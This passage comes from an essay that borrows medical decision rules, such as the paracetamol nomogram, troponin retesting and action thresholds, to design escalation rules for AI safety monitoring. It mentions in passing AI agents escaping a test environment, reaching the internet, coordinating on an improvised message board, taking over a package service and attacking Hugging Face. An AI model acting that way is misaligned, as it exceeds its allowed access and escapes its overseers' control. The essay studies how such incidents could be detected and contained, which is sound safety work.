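- a dangerous cause, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a fall from more than three feet or five stairs

| | Neurological intervention | Important brain injury |
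|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the outcome | 44 | 254 |
| Criteria applied | Five high-risk | All seven |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 100% (92–100%) | 98.4% (96–99%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 68.7% (67–70%) | 49.6% (48–51%) |
| Patients the rule would scan | 32% | 54% |

The high-risk criteria identified all 44 patients who needed an intervention, but that result could partly be luck. A rule that misses 8% of such patients would still catch 44 in a row about one time in 40. Hess and colleagues calculated that they would need 120 harmed patients, all correctly identified, to raise the lower limit of the confidence interval to 97%.

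Researchers aim for a sensitivity near 100% because doctors use this kind of rule to decide who can safely go without a scan. If the rule clears a patient who has a bleed, the patient goes home untreated and could die. An unnecessary scan takes time and money and exposes the patient to some radiation. Heerink and colleagues note that doctors care more about not missing a diagnosis than about testing efficiently. The four injuries that the full rule missed were bruises on the brain, and none needed treatment.

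High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that scans everyone misses nobody. Jin and Bullard describe an American rule that detected every abnormal scan in its study but had a specificity of 25% and would have sent 77% of patients for a scan. An AI company could tolerate that many false alarms if the next step were a short pause in an internal test, but not if it were a call to the police. It could also accept a somewhat lower sensitivity if reviewers looked again at the cases they had set aside, because they might catch a miss the second time.

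Finally, researchers ask whether the rule makes sense to the people who will use it. Hess and colleagues want it to have a clear purpose and be short and easy to apply. Simplifying a rule can make it less accurate. For example, a single age cut-off is much easier to remember, but Cowley and colleagues advise against splitting a measurement such as age into two categories, because a 64-year-old and a 65-year-old face nearly the same risk. Jin and Bullard suggested reconsidering the age criterion, which seemed to lead to many of the scans that came back normal. The staff who answer alerts should check an AI rule in the same way, because they can point out where it allows 30 minutes to establish a finding that takes three days.

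### Why the number of harmful cases sets the limit

Overfitting happens when a rule picks up chance patterns in the data used to derive it. If a team studies five violent users and all five happened to write late at night, the resulting rule may treat late-night use as a warning sign. The rule will fit those five cases very well but do worse on new ones.

Adding a million harmless conversations would show more precisely how common late-night use is, but would add no information about violent users. Researchers therefore often treat a study's effective size as the number of people with the outcome or the number without it, whichever is smaller. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional minimum of ten outcome events for each candidate parameter, roughly each weight that the researchers might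 have to estimate.

The candidates include findings that researchers try and reject, because each finding tested is another opportunity for a chance association with the outcome. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of burst appendixes in children, had 27 events and a final model with three parameters, or nine events per parameter. But the researchers had chosen one of the three from four possible signs after seeing how each related to the outcome. Counting all six parameters they had considered left 4.5 events for each. An AI team that searches its logs for thousands of phrases and keeps the best six has tested thousands of candidates.

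By this standard, the Canadian study had too few events for its main outcome, with 44 for more than 20 candidate predictors. For brain injury, it had more than ten events per candidate. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010) reports that the rule still had a sensitivity of 100% in 2,707 new patients, with a confidence interval of 91% to 100%.

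Riley and colleagues now recommend replacing the rule of ten with a calculation for each study. The sample should be large enough to estimate the overall rate of the outcome, to keep the average error in predictions small, to limit overfitting, and to prevent the model from looking much better on its own data than it really is. Researchers calculate a size for each of these aims and use the largest. The limit on overfitting often decides the matter:

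n = P ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

Here n is the number of people and P is the number of candidate parameters. S is usually 0.9, which means accepting about 10% overfitting. R² measures how well the researchers expect the findings to predict the outcome. For pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that affects about 5% of pregnant women, a model with 30 candidate parameters needs at least 5,249 women, of whom 263 would have the condition. Cutting the candidate parameters to 20 reduces this to about 3,500 women and 175 cases.

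We can apply the same formula to a hypothetical AI case. Suppose 1% of the accounts that reviewers examine closely turn out to be harmful, and the team has ten candidate parameters and is as optimistic about their predictive power as in the pre-eclampsia example. It would need about 5,500 accounts with known outcomes, including 55 harmful ones. If only 1 account in 10,000 were harmful, it would need more than fifty times as many accounts, nearly 300,000, and about 30 would still have to be harmful.

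Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* that such formulas can underestimate the sample needed, so even these figures may be too low. They add that a sample can be large enough for the average model to perform well while many individual models fall short. They prefer a sample size at which, for example, 80% of the models researchers might build would reach the target. Their software estimates this size by simulating many possible studies.

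If an AI company skips the short list of findings and trains a classifier on everything in its logs, the shortage of events gets worse. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning can need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and can remain unstable even with more than 200 per predictor.

### The signals that came to nothing

Incident databases, which consist mostly of events that ended badly, can suggest findings worth testing. If agents in many incidents had set up improvised message boards, a team should add such boards to its list of candidate findings. But a team can't calculate specificity from a database with no harmless cases. Even if every violent user in a database had asked about weapons, thousands of novelists and gamers might have asked about them too.

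Adding a few harmless cases chosen for convenience doesn't solve the problem. Cowley and colleagues say that studies comparing separately chosen groups of harmed and unharmed people are generally unsuitable because they can't show the absolute risk. Cowley and colleagues allow a nested design, in which researchers take both groups from one complete set of cases. This would suit an AI company because coding logs is slow, and only the selected cases would need it.

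Suppose a company's monitors flagged 20,000 accounts in a year, and 20 of the users later did serious harm. The team codes all 20 and a random 400 of the other 19,980, so each harmless account in the sample represents about 50. One combination of findings appears in 18 of the harmful accounts and 60 of the 400 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Among all 20,000 accounts, the combination would flag about 3,000 harmless ones along with the 18 harmful ones, a positive predictive value of about 0.6%. The team needed to code only 420 accounts to estimate all three figures, but from the 20 harmful accounts alone it could have estimated only the sensitivity.

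### What a team with too few cases can do

Very few AI teams will have 55 harmful cases of the same kind. They could study a more common outcome that comes earlier on the path to harm, as the Canadian team did when it counted 254 brain injuries as well as 44 interventions. For example, an AI team could study agents' escapes from their test environment, which should be more common than break-ins at other companies. But the agents that escape most often may not be the ones that go on to attack anyone.

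Companies could also pool their cases if they first agreed on definitions and follow-up periods. A team collecting its own cases does not have to decide at the start how many it needs. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) examine how to revise the sample size of a medical study while it is under way, which would help when nobody knows the base rate and harmful cases arrive slowly.

Responders need a rule in the meantime, and experts can write one using a few clearly defined findings, taken from past incidents and from what is known about similar dangers elsewhere. The company should label it as unvalidated. Cowley and colleagues don't recommend using even a properly derived medical rule until researchers have tested it on new patients, with a possible exception for a rule meant for a single setting, and a rule written by experts has less evidence behind it. Still, responders who follow an expert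 rule are more likely to treat similar cases alike than those relying on unaided judgement, and their decisions leave records that a later derivation study can use.

The team can measure some of the rule's properties straight away. Two reviewers can code the same 100 signals, and the team can calculate kappa without knowing any outcomes. The team can also run the rule on last month's signals and count how many it would escalate. When harm is very rare, nearly all of those signals are harmless, so the share not escalated is close to the rule's specificity. A rule that would have escalated 40% of them is probably unworkable if each escalation takes a senior person an hour. The rule's sensitivity will remain unknown until enough harmful cases have occurred, and the team should tell responders this on the label.

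## How does medicine act on patients who look well but may deteriorate?

Some rules doctors use every day began with far fewer cases than the Canadian CT Head Rule. In 1973 two doctors in Edinburgh drew a line on a graph from 64 cases of paracetamol poisoning, and hospitals still use versions of it to decide whom to treat. Sixty-four cases were enough to start with partly because the poisoning follows a fairly regular course. Doctors have at least four ways of acting on a patient who looks well but may deteriorate, and all four depend on knowing something about how the harm develops.

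### Treating by the clock

Symptoms are a poor guide after an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). Nausea can ease on the second day while the liver is getting worse, according to *Massive Acetaminophen Overdose Treated Successfully with N-Acetylcysteine, Fomepizole, and Hemodialysis*. The liver turns a small part of the drug into a toxic by-product, which glutathione normally neutralises. A large overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then kills liver cells. The antidote, acetylcysteine, helps restore glutathione.

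Doctors use a chart called the Rumack–Matthew nomogram to decide whom to treat after an acetaminophen overdose. It plots the drug's level in the blood against the hours since the overdose, and patients above the line on the chart get the antidote even if they feel well. The line slopes downwards because the body clears the drug, so a level that is reassuring at five hours may call for treatment at fifteen. *Acetylcysteine Treatment of Acetaminophen Overdose* (Rumack, 2025) recounts how Barry Rumack and Henry Matthew made the chart from 30 published cases and 34 of their own.

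The researchers counted a liver as damaged when an enzyme in the blood rose above 1,000 units per litre. They chose that figure because the laboratory had to dilute and retest any sample above it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later required a second line 25% lower as a safety margin, and British regulators have required an even lower line since 2012.

The chart starts at four hours because the body should have absorbed the drug by then, as *Educational Case* explains. An earlier test can be low because much of the drug hasn't reached the blood. *Acetaminophen concentrations prior to 4 hours of ingestion*, which looked at cases from three poison centres, also found that patients tested too early were less likely to get a test at the right time, perhaps because the early result seemed sufficient.

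Even a later result may not be final. In *Changing nomogram risk zone classification with serial testing after acute acetaminophen overdose* (2019), 131 of 1,251 patients whose first result was below the line had a later result above it. All 1,251 were tested at least twice, and doctors may have retested mainly the patients who worried them, so the share among all patients could be lower.

The method also depends on knowing when the patient took the drug, which doctors usually learn from the patient. *Uncertain timing of reported acetaminophen ingestion in an adolescent analgesic overdose* describes a 16-year-old whose blood level didn't fit his account of what he had taken and when. His liver tests were normal, but doctors started the antidote promptly. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* suggests treating without the chart when nobody knows the time and doctors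 strongly suspect a toxic overdose.

Delay makes the antidote much less effective. The table shows how many treated patients developed liver damage in the two main early studies that Rumack describes.

| Study | Treated within 10 hours | Treated at 10–24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| US national study | 32 of 527 (6.1%) | 247 of 935 (26.4%) |
| Edinburgh study | 1 of 62 (2%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |

In the Edinburgh study, 58% of the 57 patients who received no antidote developed liver damage, so those treated late did little better than those not treated. These comparisons aren't from randomised trials. The American team proposed one, but the FDA rejected it after doctors objected to withholding the antidote from some patients. People who arrive late may differ from those who arrive early, for instance because some come only once they feel ill. Still, the drop in benefit is large, appears in both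 studies and fits what researchers know about the poison.

The time since an AI agent gained access is the equivalent of the time since the overdose. When OpenAI's responders found the takeover of the package service on 5 July, the agents could have been using their access for nine days. After that long, a responder should ask both how to remove the access and what the agents have already done with it.

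Nobody seems to have even 64 comparable AI cases with recorded access times and outcomes, so no one can draw a line like Rumack and Matthew's. But an AI team could adopt two of the precautions used with that line. If the log is clean an hour after an agent gains access, responders should still keep the case open, because the agent may not have used the access yet. And if they can't establish when the access began, they should assume it began early enough for harm to be under way.

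### Acting on exposure alone

Doctors act as soon as they suspect that a child may have swallowed a button battery, the small round kind found in toys and hearing aids, without waiting for a measurement to cross a threshold. A battery stuck in the oesophagus passes a current through the tissue, producing a strong alkali that can cause serious burns within two hours. The National Capital Poison Center's *Battery Ingestion Triage and Treatment Guideline* calls for an immediate X-ray and adds: "Do not wait for symptoms to develop." The British government's product safety office, OPSS (2022), likewise tells parents to go straight to hospital even if the child has no symptoms.

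Most children who may have swallowed a button battery will come to no serious harm. *Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention of Button Battery Ingestion in Childhood* (Mubarak, Benninga and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 136,191 battery cases that put the risk of complications at 0.165%, or about 1 in 600. It also gives American figures for 2019, in which 1.5% of cases had severe complications. The two sets of cases evidently differ, but at either rate the positive predictive value of "may have swallowed a battery" is very low. This is acceptable because, as with neck injuries, an X-ray is quick.

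The X-ray shows which cases are emergencies and which can wait. If the battery is in the oesophagus, doctors should remove it at once, preferably within two hours of the child swallowing it. If it has moved further down, the child was X-rayed early and there are no symptoms, Mubarak and colleagues recommend sending the child home and taking another X-ray after 7 to 14 days unless the parents find the battery first. Earlier North American guidance advised removing a battery that was still in the stomach after two to four days. About three-quarters of batteries that get past the oesophagus leave the body within four days, and 99.9% do within 7 to 14 days, so the longer wait spares some children an unnecessary procedure.

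*Foreign Body Ingestion in Children* finds broad agreement on emergency removal of batteries from the oesophagus, though the evidence is mainly observational. The rule's biggest weakness is that it can't help unless someone suspects the child has swallowed a battery. Litovitz, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Emerging battery-ingestion hazard* (2010), had only 13 deaths to study, but found that nobody had seen the child swallow the battery in 92% of them and that doctors had misdiagnosed at least 54%.

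The AI version would start with what an agent could reach. Suppose a log shows that an agent meant to be offline has connected to the internet. Under an exposure rule, the connection alone would require the responder to pause the run and list every system and credential the agent could reach, without first asking whether it had done anything wrong. Like the X-ray, the list would determine how urgent the case was. If it included another company's servers, the case would be an emergency, but if it included only a public website, the run could probably restart with a second check scheduled. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in late May 2026, so this rule would have applied about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

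If nobody knows what kind of battery a child swallowed, the National Capital Poison Center advises assuming it was a lithium coin cell, the most dangerous common type, unless it came from a hearing aid. Similarly, a responder who doesn't know what a leaked password opens could assume it gives administrator access until someone has checked.

Exposure is less useful for judging users. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous information that its safeguards should have blocked, a reviewer can soon find out what the person received, but no quick test shows what they will do with it.

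### Measuring twice

As few as 1 in 10 patients who come to hospital with chest pain are having a heart attack (Chapman and Mills, 2020, *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*). Doctors look for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The troponin level takes time to rise, so a test soon after the pain starts can look normal. A second test shows whether the level is changing.

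*Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* describes a protocol that European and American guidelines now recommend. Doctors test the patient's blood on arrival and again an hour later. They use the two results to decide whether to rule out a heart attack, rule one in, or keep the patient under observation.

*Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients* tested the protocol on 2,286 people with chest discomfort who were also short of breath:

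| Group | Patients | Share who had a heart attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ruled out | 1,276 (56%) | 0.2% |
| Observed | 582 (26%) | 18% |
| Ruled in | 428 (19%) | 79.4% |

The protocol's sensitivity was 99.3%, but this counts as missed only the patients whom doctors wrongly ruled out. The percentages imply that about 105 of roughly 450 heart attacks were in the observed group. If doctors had sent that whole group home, sensitivity would have fallen to about 76%. If they had ruled in the whole group, they would have added about 477 false alarms. The protocol is so safe largely because doctors don't have to decide about everyone after an hour.

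Two smaller studies also found high sensitivity. In *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction*, the first assessment sorted only 13.5% of 407 patients, the assessment an hour later sorted another 46.5%, and the remaining 40% needed observation. *High-sensitivity troponin I with or without ultra-sensitive copeptin for the instant rule-out* reports four missed heart attacks among 402 patients whom the protocol ruled out. The protocol's sensitivity was 98.2% overall and 96.9% in patients whose symptoms had begun less than six hours earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it's what we would expect if some patients came in before their troponin had risen.

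An AI team could copy this by deciding in advance what to measure again and when. After the scanning alert on 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders could have recorded how many machines the agents had contacted and how many agents were using the message board, then counted both again at a set time the next day. They would have stopped the run if the counts had risen sharply. They could have closed the case if the agents had stopped using the board and contacted no new machines. Otherwise, they would have kept the case open and set a time for the next count. The second reviewer would have needed the first count to tell whether the activity was growing or declining.

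The choice of measurement also matters. In the OpenAI training run where only serious unauthorised communication rose sharply, repeating the overall count would have shown little change.

Doctors can repeat tests on patients who stay in the emergency department, but a company that bans a user has no further conversations from that account to assess. To reassess the user, the company has to rely on other evidence, such as a new account or a warning from someone who knows them.

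### Sending people home with a plan

Family doctors can't keep every feverish child under observation. They send most home and tell the parents what to watch for and when to come back, a practice called safety-netting. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) defines the advice as information that helps patients or carers recognise when they need more medical help.

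*Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* traces safety-netting to three questions that Neighbour, an earlier writer, proposed for clinicians: what will happen if their judgement is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what would they do then?

There is little evidence that safety-netting prevents harm. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, reviewed 30 studies. Their main outcomes were antibiotic use, return visits, and parents' knowledge and satisfaction, none of which shows whether doctors missed fewer serious illnesses. Written advice reduced the odds of a return visit by about a quarter, which could mean that parents avoided unnecessary visits or that some children who needed to come back did not.

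The advice can also have unwanted effects. In two studies where doctors gave parents written advice and also asked about their worries, the odds of prescribing antibiotics were 89% higher than with usual care. The evidence on prescribing was of low or very low certainty, so later studies may not confirm this. But a doctor who asks about worries will plausibly find it harder to do nothing about them. A company that invites more reports of concern may likewise take more unnecessary action.

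Better evidence may come slowly, because guidelines already recommend safety-netting and a trial that withheld it from some patients might be judged unethical. Doctors use safety-netting mostly because it is inexpensive and makes sense. Those are good enough reasons to try it with AI incidents, but not to assume that it works.

The AI counterpart is a closing note that lists the conditions for reopening a case. OpenAI's on-call staff could have written one on 27 June by answering Neighbour's questions:

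- **If we're right:** the scanning will stay inside this test and stop when the test ends.
- **If we're wrong:** another alert will involve the package service, or an agent from this test will reach the internet.
- **What we'll do then:** pause all cybersecurity tests and bring in the people who closed this case.

The outage on 4 July would have met the second condition, and the people repairing the server would have learned about the message board. We now know what happened, which makes the note easier to write, but "another alert about the same service" is an ordinary condition that someone could have chosen at the time. The note would have to be attached to the service so that the next alert showed it automatically, because the person on call in July might never have heard of the June case.

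*Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care* describes workshops in which Swedish patients and clinicians suggested asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words and making it easy for them to come back. Both suggestions would also suit an on-call team. The incoming responder could state the reopening conditions aloud at a shift change, and anyone on the team could reopen a case without having to prove that the first decision was wrong.

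Safety-netting is harder to apply to violent users because someone planning an attack has a reason to stay away, while a sick patient usually wants help and has a reason to return. After banning an account, a company could reopen the case if a new account seems to belong to the same person, or if a relative or the police make a report. But a reopening condition doesn't help if nobody can tell that it has been met, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

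### Which AI signals have a known course?

Researchers understand the process behind each of the medical examples reasonably well. A responder can copy the form of these rules without comparable knowledge of an AI incident, but the deadlines will then be guesses. Some AI signals are closer to the medical cases than others.

| Signal | How harm would follow | When the clock starts | What could prevent it |
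|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credential | Someone uses it to log in | When it became visible to others | Revoking it |
| Error in an AI-written medical note | A clinician relies on it | When the note enters the record | Correcting it before the next appointment |
| Agent with forbidden internet access | Depends on what the agent tries | At its first connection | Pausing the run |
| Violent conversation | Often unclear | Unknown, perhaps before the chat | No sure remedy |

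An exposed credential, such as a password or digital key that an agent has copied into a public file, is probably the closest AI parallel. The route to harm is clear, logs may show when the exposure began, and the obvious remedy, revoking the credential, works better the sooner it is done. Revoking it usually takes little effort, so a responder can act on exposure alone, without first calculating the risk.

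All four designs could work together here, though this combination is only a proposal. The responder would revoke the key at once and assume it had been exposed since the earliest date the logs allow. They would search the logs for its use, repeat the search a day later in case records arrived late, and reopen the case if anyone later found an account created with the key.

Even so, a stolen key differs from a poison. The body clears paracetamol at a fairly predictable rate, so after enough time a doctor can say the danger has passed. But a thief can use a key months after stealing it if nobody has revoked it, so a quiet first week is weak evidence of safety. Revoking the key also can't recover data the thief has already copied. And if an AI agent took the key, the agent may find another route, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repair.

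Harm from an error in an AI-written medical note follows a less regular course, but the patient's next appointment or repeat prescription is often already scheduled. A clinic could check the note before that date instead of choosing an arbitrary interval. This would still miss some cases, since a patient can go to an emergency department before the check.

For a violent conversation, there is no known process or date. A company could review such cases after 30 and 90 days, but it would have no equivalent of the battery figures to show whether those intervals were sensible. At Tumbler Ridge, both reviews would have taken place more than four months before the attack. A company could start collecting such figures by recording how long after a first flag a banned user opens another account, makes a new threat or comes to the attention of the police.

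## Where should the threshold for escalation be set?

The line on the paracetamol chart reflects a value judgement as well as biology. Doctors could prevent a few more deaths by giving the antidote to everyone who has taken an overdose, but many people would suffer its side effects without needing it. Whoever sets the line has to decide how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable to prevent one death, and whoever writes an escalation rule has to make the same decision about pauses, bans and calls to the police. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the usual way of reasoning about this tradeoff to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

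### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a responder thinks there is a probability p that a signal will lead to harm. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the loss if the harm occurs, and e the share of that loss that action would prevent. If the signal is harmless, acting costs C. If it isn't, acting saves L × e. Acting is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

p × L × e > (1 − p) × C

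Rearranging this gives the action threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + L × e)

Only the ratio of L to C matters, so both can be measured in any shared unit. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm and action would prevent 80% of it, the threshold is 1 ÷ 81, or about 1.2%. If action would prevent only 20% of the harm, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, so escalation requires stronger evidence even though the harm is just as bad.

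In this version, acting has a downside only when the signal is harmless. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) also describes a version in which everyone who receives a treatment bears its harms, including those who need it. The threshold is then C ÷ (L × e). At thresholds near 1%, the two versions give almost the same answer. The paper also warns against counting the risk of a bad outcome twice. If p is already the probability of an attack, L should be the full loss from an attack, not reduced again for the chance that no attack happens.

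### A threshold for each response

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors will treat possible malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. An AI company likewise needs a separate threshold for each action it might take. The table uses invented figures for a violent account, with L set at 10,000.

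| Response | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Share of loss prevented (e) | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A second person reads the conversation | 1 | 20% | 0.05% |
| Pause the account | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Refer the user to the police | 1,000 | 50% | 17% |

A second reading prevents harm only if the reader then acts on it, but it takes so little effort that it is justified at a probability more than 300 times lower than a referral is. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, a flag from the monitor raised the probability that an account was dangerous to 0.9%. On these figures, that would justify a second reading but neither of the other responses.

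The thresholds in the table compare each response with doing nothing. A company that has already paused the account should consider only what a referral would add. Here it would prevent another 40% of the loss at an extra cost of 980, so the threshold for adding a referral is 980 ÷ (980 + 4,000), or about 20%.

Medicine has a similar arrangement. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model by Pauker and others with two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and orders a test if it is in between.

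### Act now or wait for a test?

When harms appear late, the time left to intervene may be running out while the responder waits for a test. Suppose C is 1, L is 100 and the probability of harm is 2%. The responder can act today, which would prevent 80% of the loss, or wait a week for a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and act only if the result is positive.

| Choice | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of false alarms | Net value |
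|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act now | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Wait, and e falls to 20% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Wait, and e stays at 80% | 1.44 | 0.10 | 1.34 |

If the window stays open, waiting is worth more than twice as much as acting now because the test removes nine in ten false alarms. Waiting loses more than half the value of acting now if the window mostly closes. The two options are worth the same when e is about 40% after the week. A responder who doesn't know whether the window will stay open or mostly close should act now only if the probability of it closing is above about two-thirds.

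Urgency therefore depends on both how alarming the signal looks and how fast the window is closing. If a signal has a 10% probability of harm and the window will stay open, acting now is worth 7.10 and waiting for the test is worth 7.11. The responder loses nothing by waiting, even though this signal is five times as alarming as the first.

A responder may also be able to keep the window for action from closing. If pausing an AI agent for the week costs a tenth as much as a full response, then pausing it, running the test and acting only if the result is positive is worth about 1.24. That is twice the value of acting at once, and the responder doesn't have to guess how fast the window would have closed. This strongly supports OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default after a severe internal alert. Responders have no equivalent option for a person, who can still act while their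 account is paused.

### What a second review adds

In the million-account example, the monitor flagged 90 of the 100 dangerous accounts and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a human reviewer then checks all the flagged accounts with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is less accurate than the second test in the earlier example. The reviewer would keep 72 of the dangerous accounts and about 500 of the harmless ones. Overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 72%, but the positive predictive value would rise from 0.9% to nearly 13%. That is well above the invented threshold for pausing an account but below the one for calling the police.

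As before, this optimistically assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The harmless accounts that reach the reviewer are the ones the monitor flagged, and a crime novelist's research, for example, may also look dangerous to a person. If the reviewer correctly cleared only 80% of these accounts, about 2,000 would remain and the predictive value would be about 3.5%. In the worst case, the reviewer would repeat all of the monitor's mistakes and remove no false alarms.

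A reviewer who reacts to the same signs as the monitor will dismiss fewer of the accounts it flags, which helps when an account is dangerous but lets more false alarms through. A company that wants fewer false alarms should give the reviewer information the monitor didn't use, such as the account's history or a specialist's opinion.

### Comparing rules when people disagree

Is the monitor better alone or with the reviewer? The monitor alone finds 18 more dangerous users, and the two together make about 9,500 fewer mistakes about harmless ones. The answer depends on the threshold, and people will disagree about that. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare rules across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how it works with the example of prostate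 biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Each false positive therefore cancels out one-ninth of a true positive:

net benefit = (sensitivity × base rate) − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the threshold in odds form, so a 10% threshold gives 1 ÷ 9. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each rule, and also for acting on everyone and acting on no one. Multiplying net benefit by the million accounts gives the number of dangerous users found, after a deduction for false alarms.

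| Action threshold | Monitor alone | Monitor and reviewer | Escalate nobody |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| 1% | −11 | 67 | 0 |
| 10% | −1,021 | 16 | 0 |
| 20% | −2,410 | −53 | 0 |

The monitor alone is better for responses with a threshold below about 0.2%, and the combination is better between there and nearly 13%. Above that, taking no action would be better than acting on every account that passed both stages. Escalating everyone would be far worse than any of these options at all four thresholds.

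The net benefits in the table don't account for the reviewer's time. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one true case. If a company would read 1,000 accounts to find one dangerous user, reading 10,089 accounts cancels out the benefit of finding about ten. The net benefit at a 10% threshold then falls from 16 to 6.

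Some improvements are worth having at any threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies, the tool flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Because it produces fewer false positives and as many true positives, its net benefit is higher at every threshold, and companies can adopt it without first deciding how bad a false alarm is.

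When a monitor gives each account a risk score, a threshold of 2% is useful only if about 2 in 100 of the accounts with that score turn out to be dangerous. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed. An AI company can't check whether its scores match the actual risk until it knows the outcomes for enough accounts.

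### What happened when Britain lowered a threshold

Until September 2012, British hospitals treating paracetamol overdoses used one blood-level treatment line for most patients and a line half as high for those with risk factors such as poor nutrition or heavy drinking. A patient whose level was below the treatment line went without the antidote and died. The Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the government on drug safety, found nine similar deaths since 1991. It also found that doctors assessed risk factors inconsistently, and it recommended using the lower line for everyone. It further recommended giving the antidote, regardless of blood level, to anyone who had taken the drug over a period of time or at an unknown time.

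*Effect of the UK's revised paracetamol poisoning management guidelines on admissions* (Bateman, Carroll and colleagues, 2014) compared the years before and after the change at three large hospitals.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients arriving after an overdose | 1,703 | 1,854 |
| Admitted | 62.2% | 69.3% |
| Given the antidote | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| Treated patients with an adverse reaction (Edinburgh only) | 87 of 323 (26.9%) | 145 of 514 (28.2%) |

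The Commission had also told hospitals to give the first dose more slowly, hoping to reduce adverse reactions. The rate of reactions barely changed, so treating more people meant more reactions. Reactions resembling a severe allergy affected about 15% of treated patients with low paracetamol levels, compared with 3% of those with high levels. Lowering the line therefore adds the patients least likely to need the antidote and most likely to react badly to it.

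Bateman and colleagues estimated that the change cost the health service £8.3 million a year. The Commission had predicted that it would save one life every 2.1 years, so each death avoided would cost £17.4 million. Bateman and colleagues' national figures imply about 15,900 extra treatments a year, or roughly 33,000 for each death avoided. The University of Edinburgh's *Paracetamol poisoning costing NHS millions* gives a similar figure of more than 31,000. If the prediction was right, Britain in effect set an action threshold of about 0.003% for these patients.

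The benefit is the least reliable number here, because the Commission predicted it and nobody measured it. None of the 3,557 patients needed a specialist liver unit in either year, so the study was far too small to detect a change in deaths. Some earlier deaths below the old line may have gone unreported, which would make the change better value than it looks. But Bateman and colleagues think the true number of these deaths would have to be many times higher to bring the cost within the usual limits.

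The new rule did make treatment more consistent. The three hospitals gave the antidote to between 30% and 39% of patients before the change, and each gave it to about half afterwards. Britain has kept the lower line, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference guide for doctors.

But the change couldn't help most of the people who die. *HiSNAP trial* puts British deaths from paracetamol-induced liver failure at about three a week, and Bateman and colleagues report that the great majority are people who came to hospital late, took the drug over a period of time or took too much by accident. Changing the treatment threshold doesn't help someone who arrives too late for the antidote to work. Similarly, a lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account if no monitor had flagged it.

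### The costs of escalating too readily

A police referral can seriously harm someone who never intended to hurt anyone. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In August 2026, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September police had not arrested or charged him. About six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and then said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

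Neither case is a proven false alarm, and ignoring either message would be hard to defend. But both show how much a referral can harm a user whose explanation is true. The August case also raises the question of speed, because the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If the threat was serious enough to report, much of the time available to intervene could have passed by then.

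Loss of privacy affects many more people than police visits do. In the million-account example, someone would read the private conversations of 9,999 harmless users to find 90 dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives privacy as the reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, although the company does refer threats against other people. In the formula, a police visit to someone in distress may have a high C and possibly a low e.

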